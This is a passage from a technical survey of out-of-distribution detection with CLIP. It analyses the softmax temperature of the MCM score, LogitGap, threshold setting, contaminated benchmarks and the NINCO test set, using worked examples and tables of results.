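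At $\tau = 0.01$ the approximation breaks down, since the two terms for the clear husky are 8.0 and 8.2. A different form of the score is more useful there:

$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ge 2} e^{-(s_{(1)} - s_{(j)})/\tau}},$$

with the cosines sorted from largest to smallest. Each rival name adds a term to the denominator, and the term shrinks quickly with the rival's distance from the best match. At $\tau = 0.01$, a rival 0.02 behind adds 0.14 and a rival 0.10 behind adds 0.00005. The four rivals of the wolf's best match add 0.37 in total. The ambiguous dog has one rival exactly level with the best match, which adds 1 and caps the score at 0.50 no matter how badly the other three names fit.

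As the temperature approaches zero, MCM ranks pictures only by the gap between the best match and the runner-up. Ming and colleagues tested this gap as a score on ImageNet-1k. Its average FPR95 over the usual four OOD sets was 89.19%, compared with 42.74% for MCM at $\tau = 1$. Many ImageNet classes resemble each other, and the two "crane" classes have identical prototypes. At $\tau = 0.01$, no picture of a crane can score above 0.50, while at $\tau = 1$ the duplicate raises the mean of 1,000 cosines by only about 0.0001.

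### Subtracting the average prototype

The subtraction has a geometric meaning. With $\bar t$ for the average of the $K$ text prototypes and $z$ scaled to length one,

$$s_k - \bar s = z \cdot t_k - z \cdot \bar t = z \cdot (t_k - \bar t).$$

At $\tau = 1$, MCM is therefore nearly the same as centring the text prototypes (subtracting their mean $\bar t$ from each) and taking the largest dot product with the picture's embedding $z$. Centring removes the term $z \cdot \bar t$, which measures how well a picture matches the class names in general. This term includes whatever the prototypes share, such as the template wording and the offset from the modality gap. Because it is the same for every class, removing it changes how pictures rank against each other but not which class each one gets.

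Centring the images instead can change the predicted class. The linear correction in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* moves the two clusters together by subtracting $\alpha g$ from every image and adding it to every text, where $g$ is the vector from the mean text to the mean image and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Before rescaling to length one, moving the images changes the score of class $k$ by $-\alpha\, g \cdot t_k$, which varies between classes. At $\alpha = 0.5$, classes that gained more from the shift received more predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 over ten datasets. That experiment measured only classification, but the algebra shows that MCM avoids this particular problem.

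Centring discards some evidence. Suppose a picture of a sofa has a cosine of 0.19 with "husky" and 0.10 with each of the other four breeds. Its largest cosine is far below the dogs' 0.27, so the raw score rejects it easily. But its MCM score at $\tau = 1$ is 0.2148, just below the clear husky's 0.2165. All five prototypes describe dogs, so their average points towards dogs in general, which is the direction in which a sofa differs most from a husky. The classifier weights in the beagle and husky example of the class-means section had the same limitation.

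The softmax should therefore help when the label set covers many kinds of things, and hurt when all the classes are of one kind and the OOD images show another.

### Results with and without the softmax

The comparison by Ming and colleagues mostly fits this expectation. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for CLIP-B/16, averaged over the usual four OOD sets. MCM uses $\tau = 1$.

| ID set | Largest cosine | MCM |
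|---|---|---|
| Stanford-Cars | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Oxford-Pet | 0.14 | 1.70 |
| Food-101 | 2.37 | 1.86 |
| ImageNet-10 | 2.22 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet-20 | 13.93 | 2.60 |
| ImageNet-1k | 69.08 | 42.74 |

The softmax made a large difference on ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-20. On Oxford-Pet, whose classes are cat and dog breeds, it multiplied the error rate by twelve, though the rate remained low. On Food-101, MCM had the better average only because of Textures, where FPR95 fell from 8.33% to 4.04%, and the largest cosine was better on the other three OOD sets. The number of classes doesn't explain the pattern, because ImageNet-10 has fewer classes than Oxford-Pet. The ImageNet-10 classes are more varied, however, and include a warplane, a Siamese cat and a garbage truck.

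*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) gives a newer comparison on seven ID sets, again in FPR95. CUB contains bird species, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. MaxLogit ranks images in the same order as the largest cosine, because CLIP's logits are its cosines times a constant. MSP and MCM are both the largest softmax value, so they presumably differ in temperature, with MSP keeping CLIP's own 0.01.

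| ID set | MSP | MaxLogit | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 64.6 | 60.0 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | 35.4 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.3 | 12.2 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 35.3 |
| Food | 20.3 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CUB | 38.7 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| MNIST | 48.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |

MCM was better on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, while the raw maximum was better on food, birds and digits, with an especially wide gap on the digits (MNIST). The ten digits have much in common that distinguishes them from other images, and centring removes it. CIFAR-100 is an exception, because the raw maximum did slightly better although its classes are varied. MSP was the worst of the three on every set. For the dog app, these results suggest using the raw maximum to detect sofas and MCM to detect wolves, but the app will receive pictures of both.

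Measurements by Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show where the improvement on ImageNet-1k comes from. They averaged the largest cosine, and the mean of the other cosines, over all pictures of each set with CLIP-B/16. (They give the values multiplied by 100.)

| Pictures | Largest cosine | Mean of the others | Difference |
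|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (ID) | 0.308 | 0.173 | 0.135 |
| iNaturalist | 0.265 | 0.179 | 0.086 |
| SUN | 0.267 | 0.179 | 0.088 |
| Textures | 0.287 | 0.189 | 0.098 |

Texture pictures match all the names slightly better than ImageNet pictures do, so their largest cosine is only 0.021 below that of ID pictures, while the gap in the difference column is 0.037. On iNaturalist the gap grows only from 0.043 to 0.049, yet Ming and colleagues found that MCM cut FPR95 there from 61.66% to 30.91%. The small change in the average gap can't account for this drop. A likely reason is that ID pictures vary in how well they match all the names, and subtracting each picture's mean cosine removes this variation.

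### The theorem

Ming and colleagues also offer a proof that the softmax helps. Let $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$ be the threshold on the largest cosine and $\lambda$ the threshold on MCM, each set to accept 95% of ID pictures. Their assumption is that some number $\delta$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K} \big(s_{(2)} - s_{(j)}\big) < \delta$$

for every OOD picture. In words, once the best match is set aside, an OOD picture fits all the remaining names about equally well. For the wolf above, the left side is 0.005. The theorem then states that MCM accepts no larger a share of OOD pictures than the largest cosine does, for any temperature above

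$$T = \frac{\lambda (K-1)\big(\lambda_{\text{raw}} + \delta - s_{(2)}\big)}{K\lambda - 1}.$$

The proof shows that any OOD picture that passes the MCM threshold would also have passed the raw one.

1. A picture passes the MCM threshold if $\sum_j e^{-(s_{(1)} - s_{(j)})/\tau} < 1/\lambda$.
2. Because $e^u \ge 1 + u$ for every $u$, the sum is at least $K - \sum_j (s_{(1)} - s_{(j)})/\tau$. A picture that passes must therefore satisfy $\sum_j (s_{(1)} - s_{(j)}) > (K - 1/\lambda)\,\tau$.
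3. Each difference $s_{(1)} - s_{(j)}$ is the sum of $s_{(1)} - s_{(2)}$ and $s_{(2)} - s_{(j)}$. By the assumption, the total over all $j$ is less than $(K-1)(s_{(1)} - s_{(2)} + \delta)$.
4. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives $s_{(1)} > s_{(2)} - \delta + \dfrac{(K - 1/\lambda)\,\tau}{K-1}$.
5. If the right side is at least $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$, the picture also passes the raw threshold. Solving for $\tau$ gives $T$.

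Ming and colleagues check the condition on ImageNet-100 and iNaturalist, using the cosines given in the previous section: $\lambda_{\text{raw}} \approx 0.26$, $\delta \approx 0.03$ and $s_{(2)} \approx 0.23$. They estimate $\lambda \approx 0.011$ from a plot of the MCM scores at $\tau = 1$. These values give $T \approx 0.65$. Since $\tau = 1$ is greater than $T$, they conclude that the softmax is provably better in this case. In the experiment, the softmax lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points.

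However, the check is sensitive to small errors in $\lambda$. The denominator $K\lambda - 1$ is 0.10 when $\lambda = 0.011$ but only 0.05 when $\lambda = 0.0105$. At the lower value, $T$ rises to about 1.25 and the theorem would no longer cover $\tau = 1$. It is hard to read a threshold off a plot accurately enough to tell 0.0110 from 0.0105.

$T$ is also not a constant, because it depends on $s_{(2)}$, which differs from picture to picture. For an OOD picture whose second-highest cosine is 0.18 instead of 0.23, $T$ is 1.20 even with $\lambda = 0.011$. A constant that covers every OOD picture would have to use the smallest $s_{(2)}$ among them.

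More seriously, $T$ contains $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ changes with the temperature. Let $m$ be the difference between the largest cosine and the mean that 95% of ID pictures exceed. At high temperatures $\lambda \approx (1 + m/\tau)/K$, so that $K\lambda - 1 \approx m/\tau$ and

$$T \approx \tau \cdot \frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\lambda_{\text{raw}} + \delta - s_{(2)}}{m}.$$

$T$ grows in proportion to $\tau$, so a designer can't satisfy $\tau > T$ simply by raising the temperature. With many classes, the condition becomes approximately

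$$m > \lambda_{\text{raw}} + \delta - s_{(2)},$$

and $\tau$ has dropped out. In the ImageNet-100 example the right side is 0.06. A threshold of 0.011 corresponds to $m \approx 0.095$, which satisfies the condition, and a threshold of 0.0105 to $m \approx 0.049$, which doesn't.

Read this way, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when nearly every ID picture's largest cosine exceeds its own average by more than a certain margin and OOD pictures match the names evenly. On Oxford-Pet, MCM at $\tau = 1$ accepted more OOD pictures than the largest cosine did, so at least some of the pictures must not have met these conditions.

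### Logit-gap scores

If MCM at $\tau = 1$ is nearly the largest cosine minus the mean, a detector could use that difference directly and dispense with the temperature. Liang, Hou and colleagues do this with a score they call LogitGap:

$$S_{\text{gap}}(x) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} \big(s_{(1)} - s_{(j)}\big).$$

With $N = K$, the score is the largest cosine minus the mean of all the others. This equals $\frac{K}{K-1}(s_{(1)} - \bar s)$, so it ranks pictures exactly as MCM does in the limit of high temperature. The new feature is the option of a smaller $N$, which compares the best match only with the next few. Liang, Hou and colleagues argue that low-ranked class names fit ID and OOD pictures equally badly and add only noise.

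For the three pictures above, the choice of $N$ has much the same effect as the choice of temperature.

| $N$ | Clear husky | Wolf | Husky or malamute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.020 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.000 |

At $N = 2$, only the runner-up counts, and the ambiguous dog scores below the wolf, as it did at $\tau = 0.01$. Liang, Hou and colleagues set $N$ to 20% of the number of classes for large label sets and 50% for small ones.

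They also propose using 100 ID images to choose $N$. The method blends pairs of the image embeddings, adds noise when the label set is large, and treats the results as artificial OOD images. It then picks the $N$ for which the runners-up of the artificial images exceed those of the real ones by the most. For ImageNet-1k this gave $N = 88$, compared with 200 under the 20% rule.

They tested the score on OOD sets harder than the usual four. NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD contain objects outside ImageNet-1k, and the first two rows show averages over these three sets. The figures are FPR95 for CLIP-B/16, with $N$ set by the fixed rule.

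| ID set | OOD set | Largest cosine | MCM | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | three harder sets | 77.47 | 78.83 | 75.18 |
| ImageNet-100 | three harder sets | 46.68 | 49.94 | 44.16 |
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 8.40 | 6.40 | 3.80 |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 20.20 | 22.60 | 14.00 |

LogitGap was best in every row. Choosing $N$ from the 100 pictures changed the results by less than a point. Using the squares, square roots or exponentials of the gaps also changed the ImageNet-1k results by less than a point.

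The softmax's 26-point advantage on ImageNet-1k disappears here, and the largest cosine has a slightly lower FPR95 than MCM. MCM's AUROC is only 0.2 points higher (77.15% against 76.96%). The size of the softmax's benefit therefore depends on the OOD pictures as well as on the label set. All three scores accept about three quarters of the OOD pictures in that row, so none of them would be much use as a safeguard there.

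Liang, Hou and colleagues also state a theorem, that LogitGap accepts no more OOD pictures than MCM if MCM's temperature exceeds $2(K-1)$. For ImageNet-1k, this means a temperature of at least 1,998. With $N = K$, the two scores rank pictures almost identically at such temperatures, so there is hardly any room for one to beat the other. The proof doesn't establish the claim either. It requires

$$\tau \ge 2(K-1)\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda - 1/K},$$

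and the fraction on the right grows with the temperature, roughly as $\tau/m$. With 1,000 classes and $m = 0.1$, the right side is about 20,000 times $\tau$, so no temperature satisfies the condition. The case for LogitGap rests on the experiments, and on a well-chosen $N$.

### Why the softmax often hurts ordinary classifiers

In ordinary classifiers, replacing MSP with the maximum logit or energy often improves detection, as earlier sections described. Ming and colleagues explain the contrast with CLIP by how the models were trained. Cross-entropy penalises a classifier for giving similar logits to all classes, so its largest logit is already far above the rest, and a softmax exaggerates the gap, making the classifier overconfident. CLIP's cosine similarities are nearly uniform, and Ming and colleagues argue that a softmax magnifies the small differences between them.

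The first half of this explanation is more accurate than the second. MCM helps by subtracting the mean, which changes the order of the pictures. At $\tau = 1$ the softmax doesn't magnify anything, since all five classes in the worked example get values close to 0.20. Magnifying the scores wouldn't help anyway, because AUROC and FPR95 stay the same when a score is stretched without reordering the pictures.

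Ordinary classifiers need this subtraction less. The changes that one gradient step makes to the weight vectors, given in the class-means section, sum to zero over the classes because the probabilities sum to one. Plain gradient descent therefore never gives the weight vectors a common component, and the maximum logit is already roughly centred. CLIP's text prototypes, in contrast, share a large common component, since even unrelated captions have an average cosine of about 0.51.

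The scale of the logits also differs. In a ResNet-50 that Liang, Hou and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the largest logit for ID pictures averaged 9.02 and the other logits averaged −0.12, a difference of about 9.1. For CLIP on ImageNet-1k, the difference was 0.135. Applying a softmax at temperature 1 to the classifier's logits is thus much like applying one at temperature 0.015 to CLIP's cosines. In that range, the classes closest to the top match have the most influence on the score, and ambiguous pictures score low.

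The problem is worst when a picture contains several classes. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on MS-COCO photographs, which often show several labelled objects, and found that using MSP instead of the maximum logit lowered AUROC by 19.6%.

A higher temperature should then help ordinary classifiers too. ODIN, a detector that also slightly perturbs its input images, uses a high temperature. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, expanded the softmax score at high temperature and found that it depends mainly on two quantities. One is the average difference between the largest logit and the others, which is LogitGap with $N = K$. The other is the average of the squared differences, which lowers the score but matters less as the temperature rises.

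They noticed that the squared term penalises ID pictures in particular. At the same average difference, ID pictures tend to have a higher average squared difference, because some classes resemble each other and others don't. A picture of a dog, for example, gets a fairly high logit for "cat" and a very low one for "truck". In their tests on CIFAR-10, raising the temperature to about 100 improved detection, and raising it further made little difference. Dividing a typical logit difference of 9.1 by 100 gives 0.09, which is close to CLIP's 0.135 at $\tau = 1$, so the two temperatures put the softmax in the same regime.

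For classifiers, MSP can do better than the maximum logit. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Liang, Hou and colleagues, MSP had an average FPR95 of 37.17%, against 48.23% for the maximum logit, with almost the same AUROC. LogitGap's average FPR95 was 34.91%.

Temperature probably also explains the disagreement left open in the previous section, where a softmax made CLIP a worse detector in the tests by Galil and colleagues. CLIP normally classifies with a softmax temperature of 0.01. If Galil and colleagues kept that setting, their result agrees with the seven-set table above, where MSP was worse than the raw maximum on every set and MCM was better on ImageNet. Their test also included hard OOD classes, on which MCM has little or no advantage even at its best temperatures.

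### Quoting and choosing the temperature

*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) gives CLIP's temperature as 0.01, the divisor in the formula above. Other authors give the inverse, 100, because implementations usually multiply the cosines by 100 instead. A reader who takes 100 as the temperature and sets $\tau = 100$ in the MCM formula gets almost the same ranking as with $\tau = 1$, whereas multiplying the cosines by 100 is equivalent to setting $\tau = 0.01$ and gives much worse results on ImageNet.

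The same confusion can arise if the model's output already includes the factor. The logits that Liang, Hou and colleagues list for CLIP are cosines multiplied by 100, so applying a softmax with $\tau = 1$ to them is the same as applying one with $\tau = 0.01$ to the cosines. With 1,000 classes, MCM scores between 0.001 and 0.0013 indicate that a program uses a temperature around 1, while scores spread widely between 0 and 1 indicate a temperature around 0.01.

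Very high temperatures also cause a numerical problem. At $\tau = 100$ with 1,000 classes, all scores lie between 0.001000 and 0.001002. Half precision, which many graphics cards use to save memory, can represent only two or three values in that range, so most pictures would have tied scores. Computing $s_{(1)} - \bar s$ directly avoids this.

An app that shows users a confidence for the predicted breed needs a different temperature to compute that confidence. The standard method is to choose the temperature that minimises the average negative log probability of the correct class over labelled pictures. This makes the probabilities more realistic without changing the predicted class, but it is not meant to separate ID from OOD pictures. The app can compute the cosines once and apply both temperatures.

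MCM works well across a wide range of temperatures on general photographs, but this isn't true of every related score or setting. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats the best value as dependent on the dataset. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) varied $\tau$ from 0.001 to 2.0 for a score that uses prompts for both ID and OOD classes, and found the score stable only within part of that range.

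The clearest counterexample is *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024), which adds to the softmax many words for things outside the label set. With ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution dataset, the method worked best at $\tau = 0.01$. Average FPR95 was 25.49% at $\tau = 0.004$ and 58.95% at $\tau = 1.58$.

This is because the score adds up the softmax values of all the ID names instead of taking the largest. At a high temperature, the sum depends on the average cosine over all 1,000 ID names, which barely changes when a picture of a beagle matches one name very well. At a low temperature, the best match dominates the sum. A second ID name that matches almost as well doesn't lower the score, because its softmax value is added to the same total.

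## How zero-shot and classifier versions compare

A zero-shot detector makes its prototypes from class names, while a classifier version makes them from labelled images. The choice affects what the designer has to collect, how accurately the system classifies the images it accepts, and how well it rejects out-of-distribution images.

### What each version needs

| | Text prototypes | Class means | Trained last layer |
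|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled ID pictures | none | a few per class can be enough | usually the full training set |
| Source of the prototypes | text encoder | averaged picture embeddings | weights learned with cross-entropy |
| Largest cosine for an ID picture | about 0.3 in CLIP | much higher, since it compares pictures with pictures | up to nearly 1 |
| ImageNet-1k accuracy | 73.28% with CLIP-L/14 | same as the classifier that supplies the labels | 84.12% with a linear probe on CLIP-L/14 |
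| Adding a class | type its name | average its pictures | retrain the layer |
| Setting a 95% threshold | needs ID pictures | needs ID pictures | needs ID pictures |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found the value of nearly 1 for in-distribution images in convolutional networks trained on TinyImageNet. The accuracies come from Ming and colleagues. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the frozen image embeddings, so the two accuracies come from the same image encoder and differ only in the weights applied to the embeddings.

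This difference in accuracy matters to users even if both systems reject OOD pictures equally well. If the dog app had the same accuracies, the zero-shot version would mislabel about 27 of every 100 dogs and the linear probe about 16. A 95% threshold rejects only about five of those 100 dogs, so users would see at least 22 wrong breed names from the zero-shot version and at least 11 from the probe. The accuracy gap is smaller on some tasks. On Food-101, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 86.3% to 92.5% and left detection about the same (AUROC was 99.4% for zero-shot MCM and 99.5% for MSP after fine-tuning).

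Text prototypes are most useful when labelled pictures are scarce. Ming and colleagues point out that some of their datasets have only 30 to 100 training pictures per class, which makes fine-tuning difficult. A text-based system can also serve many tasks with one model. The developer of the dog app could add a mode for cat breeds just by storing another list of prototypes. Class means on a frozen encoder also allow this, but someone has to collect pictures of each breed.

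### Setting the threshold

The MCM score is zero-shot because it requires only the names of a task's classes, but a complete detector also needs a threshold for accepting or rejecting pictures. Ming and colleagues say that a new task requires only class names, yet they set the threshold so that 95% of ID pictures pass, which requires knowing how ID pictures score.

The pictures don't need class labels, and a small number is enough. If the designer scores 100 randomly chosen dog pictures and uses the fifth-lowest score as the threshold, the app will accept about 95% of future dog pictures on average, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With 20 pictures and the lowest score as the threshold, the average is about the same but the standard deviation is 4.5 points. The pictures have to resemble those the app will receive. Sharp studio portraits would probably score higher than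 blurry phone photos, so a threshold based on the portraits would reject too many users' dog pictures.

Benchmark results don't show this drawback, because FPR95 sets the threshold using the scores of the ID test images. Every method, zero-shot or not, therefore gets a threshold that fits the test set exactly.

Some recent methods estimate the threshold from the unlabelled pictures that arrive in use. Ye, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *TTL*, use a rule from earlier work on test-time training. It assumes that the scores form two groups, a high one for ID pictures and a low one for OOD pictures, and picks the threshold that makes the two groups as compact as possible:

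$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_\lambda \Big[\text{Var}\{S(x) : S(x) > \lambda\} + \text{Var}\{S(x) : S(x) \le \lambda\}\Big].$$

Suppose eight pictures have largest cosines of 0.31, 0.30, 0.29, 0.28, 0.27, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20. Cutting between 0.27 and 0.22 gives the two groups variances of 0.00020 and 0.00007, which total 0.00027. Moving the cut by one picture in either direction raises the total to about 0.0009, so choosing the cut with the smallest total finds the gap without any labels.

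The rule fails if there is only one group. If the app receives just the first five pictures, all of them dogs, the rule still divides them. The smallest total comes from cutting off either the lowest two or the lowest three, so it would reject about half of the dogs. The rule also needs a batch of pictures, whereas a phone app usually gets one at a time. It doesn't aim for any particular acceptance rate either.

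*TTL* uses the rule only to assign provisional labels, which it then learns from. Ye and colleagues report their final results as FPR95 and AUROC, which don't show how well the estimated threshold would work as a decision rule.

### MCM against trained detectors

Ming and colleagues compared MCM with several trained detectors, using ImageNet-1k as the ID set and the usual four OOD sets. MOS, by Huang and Li, divides the classes into groups during training. They ran it on BiT, a large pretrained ResNet. The last row gives results for an ordinary vision transformer fully fine-tuned on ImageNet. All figures are percentages.

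| Detector | Network | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, zero-shot | CLIP-B/16 | 42.74 | 90.77 | 67.01 |
| MCM, zero-shot | CLIP-L/14 | 38.17 | 91.49 | 73.28 |
| MSP, linear probe | CLIP-B/16 | 59.89 | 82.04 | 79.39 |
| MSP, linear probe | CLIP-L/14 | 53.71 | 85.68 | 84.12 |
| Energy, linear probe | CLIP-B/16 | 35.92 | 92.26 | 79.39 |
| Energy, linear probe | CLIP-L/14 | 29.42 | 93.50 | 84.12 |
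| MOS | BiT | 39.97 | 90.11 | 75.16 |
| Fine-tuned transformer | ViT-L | 43.65 | 88.96 | 84.05 |

With CLIP-L/14, MCM does slightly better than MOS and much better than MSP on a linear probe, which is a strong result for a method that builds its prototypes without ImageNet images. But the energy score on the same linear probe has a lower FPR95 than MCM, by about 7 points on CLIP-B/16 and 9 on CLIP-L/14. Averaging five prompts closes only a third of the gap on CLIP-L/14.

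The energy and MSP rows use the same weights, yet their FPR95 differs by 24 points, so the choice of score mattered more here than the choice between text prototypes and trained weights. MCM and MSP use the same formula on different inputs, and the linear probe's logits are probably spread widely enough that the softmax behaves as it does at a low temperature. If so, MCM's lead over MSP is weak evidence about whether class names or images make better prototypes. The comparison doesn't include a direct test, which would apply one score to both at matched temperatures.

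### Mahalanobis distance on CLIP features

Ming and colleagues also compared text prototypes with image prototypes by running the Mahalanobis detector on features from CLIP-B's image encoder. On ImageNet-1k, its AUROC averaged 73.14% over the four OOD sets, while MCM's averaged 90.77%. They conclude that MCM is easier to use and more robust, because the Mahalanobis detector has to invert a covariance matrix, which takes a lot of computation and becomes inaccurate when images are scarce.

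This result doesn't show that text prototypes beat class means under cosine similarity, because the low score for CLIP may come from the distance used, the lack of normalisation or both, rather than from the use of images. Ming and colleagues left the features unnormalised on the grounds that a Gaussian distribution fits unit-length vectors poorly. But as the class-means section described, the unnormalised version can do badly on ImageNet even where the class-mean cosine does well, and normalising often helps a great deal.

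The obvious missing experiment is to compute class means with the unmodified CLIP image encoder and threshold the largest cosine. The closest evidence comes from the tests described below, in which Bitterwolf and colleagues included four CLIP models that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet. For three of these models, the class-mean cosine had a lower FPR95 than the unnormalised Mahalanobis distance, by up to 18 points. For the fourth, it was one point higher. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest the cosine suits these models because CLIP was trained with cosine similarity.

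### Test sets that contain ID objects

Some images in the common OOD sets for ImageNet-1k show objects from ImageNet classes, which affects these comparisons. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each set and, ignoring unclear cases, found such objects in 59.5% of those from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard, 25.6% from Textures, 20.2% from ImageNet-O, 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from the iNaturalist plants.

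Some of this contamination comes from overlap between the class lists. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has a class "hay". In other cases the OOD class doesn't overlap with an ID class, but an image contains an ID object, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

Contaminated benchmarks include pictures labelled out-of-distribution that contain objects from in-distribution classes, so a detector can be marked wrong for recognising those objects. In one example, a picture of a flying fox has oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the picture as in-distribution, which the benchmark counts as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected the picture, which counts as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated pictures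 from Places, the transformer's FPR95 improved by 19.6% with MSP and by 26.3% with the Mahalanobis distance. The contaminated set had therefore understated the better detector's advantage.

The size of the problem is easy to estimate. Suppose a share $c$ of the OOD set contains ID objects. An ideal detector would treat these pictures like any other ID pictures and accept 95% of them, while rejecting everything else. Its measured FPR95 would be

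$$0.95\,c,$$

instead of zero. The table compares this value with the results of Ming and colleagues. The Bitterwolf survey doesn't cover SUN, the fourth set.

| OOD set | Share with ID objects | Ideal detector | MOS | MCM, CLIP-L/14 | Energy, CLIP-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5 | 2.4 | 9.28 | 28.38 | 10.62 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 24.3 | 60.43 | 59.88 | 44.35 |
| Places | 59.5 | 56.5 | 49.54 | 35.42 | 32.25 |

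On Places, all three detectors have a lower FPR95 than the ideal detector, which is possible only if they reject many pictures that contain ImageNet objects. MCM, for instance, accepted only 35.42% of all the pictures, so it must have rejected at least 40% of those containing ImageNet objects. If a seashore in the background shouldn't count as an ImageNet object, then the test measures whether the detector responds to a change of scene as much as whether it responds to a new class.

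MCM outperforms MOS on the more contaminated sets, leading by 14 points on Places and 12 on SUN. On iNaturalist, the only one of the three surveyed sets that is nearly clean, MOS leads MCM by 19 points and the energy score leads it by 18. Contamination may not be the only reason, since iNaturalist contains plants and the other two sets contain scenes. Still, the claim that zero-shot detection matches trained detectors has the least support on the cleanest set.

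### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects). It contains 5,879 pictures in 64 OOD classes, more than half of which are species of plants, animals and other organisms. They checked every picture by hand, with the five most likely ImageNet classes shown next to it, and removed any that contained even part of an ID object or that they were unsure about.

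They also interpreted the ImageNet class names broadly. The class "orangutan" lists the scientific name of the Bornean species, but a photograph of a Sumatran orangutan also fits the everyday word, so they left it out of NINCO. The northern elephant seal is clearly not a sea lion and would count as OOD. A detector shouldn't lose points for accepting a picture that a reasonable person would give an ID label.

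The tests covered 26 ImageNet classifiers and eleven scores. One of the scores, which they call Cos, is the maximum cosine score with class means as prototypes, so it is essentially class typical matching (CTM). (The formula in the appendix divides only by the length of the prototype, but the text describes a cosine similarity.) The other cosine score is the relative cosine score, RCos, which applies MCM's softmax to the same cosines:

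$$S_{\text{RCos}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{\cos(\mu_k, z)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\cos(\mu_j, z)}}.$$

RCos has no temperature, which is the same as setting $\tau = 1$. As with MCM, the score therefore depends mainly on the largest cosine minus the average cosine, so RCos roughly amounts to centring the class means. The approximation is looser than for CLIP's text prototypes because cosines between images and class means can spread more widely. In a network with strong neural collapse, the centred means are parallel to the classifier's weights, so RCos moves back towards comparing inputs with those weights.

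For each detector, Bitterwolf and colleagues computed FPR95 separately for the 64 classes and averaged the results, so each class counts equally. The table shows some of these averages. The zero-shot rows use text prototypes, and their RCos column lists MCM.

| Network | Pretraining | MSP | Mahalanobis | Cos | RCos or MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 51.9 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 45.0 |
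| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 47.2 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 42.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | none | 64.7 | 65.8 | 61.3 | 58.6 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 72.4 | 85.9 | 63.0 | 62.1 |
| BiT-S | none | 78.8 | 83.5 | 72.1 | 84.1 |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned | CLIP | 64.9 | 55.7 | 56.6 | 54.3 |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned | CLIP, then ImageNet-12k | 48.8 | 57.7 | 39.3 | 39.1 |
| ViT-B, zero-shot | CLIP | – | – | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| ViT-L, zero-shot | CLIP | – | – | 72.5 | 67.1 |

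Both class-mean scores, Cos and RCos, beat MSP on 23 of the 26 classifiers. The mean FPR95 over all 26 is 62.9% for MSP, 57.0% for Cos and 55.9% for RCos. RCos beats Cos on 20 of them, but it can fail badly, as on BiT-S. Relative Mahalanobis distance averages slightly better than both, at 54.7%. The unnormalised Mahalanobis distance gives the best single result, 27.5% on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but it does worse than MSP on many other networks. Cos and RCos are fairly safe choices for a designer who can't test every score.

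Results differed widely between classes, which the averages don't show. On the pretrained ViT-B, switching from MSP to Cos lowered FPR95 from 76% to 14% on the redbreast sunfish and from 97% to 32% on Windsor chairs, but raised it from 67% to 100% on spaghetti bolognese. The networks tended to confuse this dish with the ImageNet class "carbonara", presumably because pasta with a different sauce shares most of what the class mean captures.

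Zero-shot CLIP did much worse than the best classifiers, and Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that it isn't competitive with them. The closest to a controlled comparison uses CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder in both versions. Zero-shot MCM has a mean FPR95 of 79.8%, while the version fine-tuned on ImageNet reaches 54.3% with RCos. However, fine-tuning changed the encoder, and the fine-tuned version also uses larger images (384 pixels wide instead of 224), so the 25-point gap reflects ImageNet training as a whole, not just the use of class means.

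### Blank and synthetic pictures

NINCO comes with 17 "unit tests", each with 400 artificial pictures of one kind, such as solid black, solid white, random noise, coloured stripes or blurred blobs. A faulty camera or covered lens could produce some of these. Bitterwolf and colleagues count a detector as failing a test if it accepts more than 10% of the pictures.

Cos and RCos each failed more than one test on 7 of the 26 classifiers, while the two Mahalanobis distances did so on at least 21. On a ConvNeXt without extra pretraining, for instance, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey picture. Cos accepted none of them, but it accepted 27.5% of the pictures with horizontal stripes. So relative Mahalanobis distance would be a risky choice for a camera that sometimes fails, even though it had a small lead on natural photographs.

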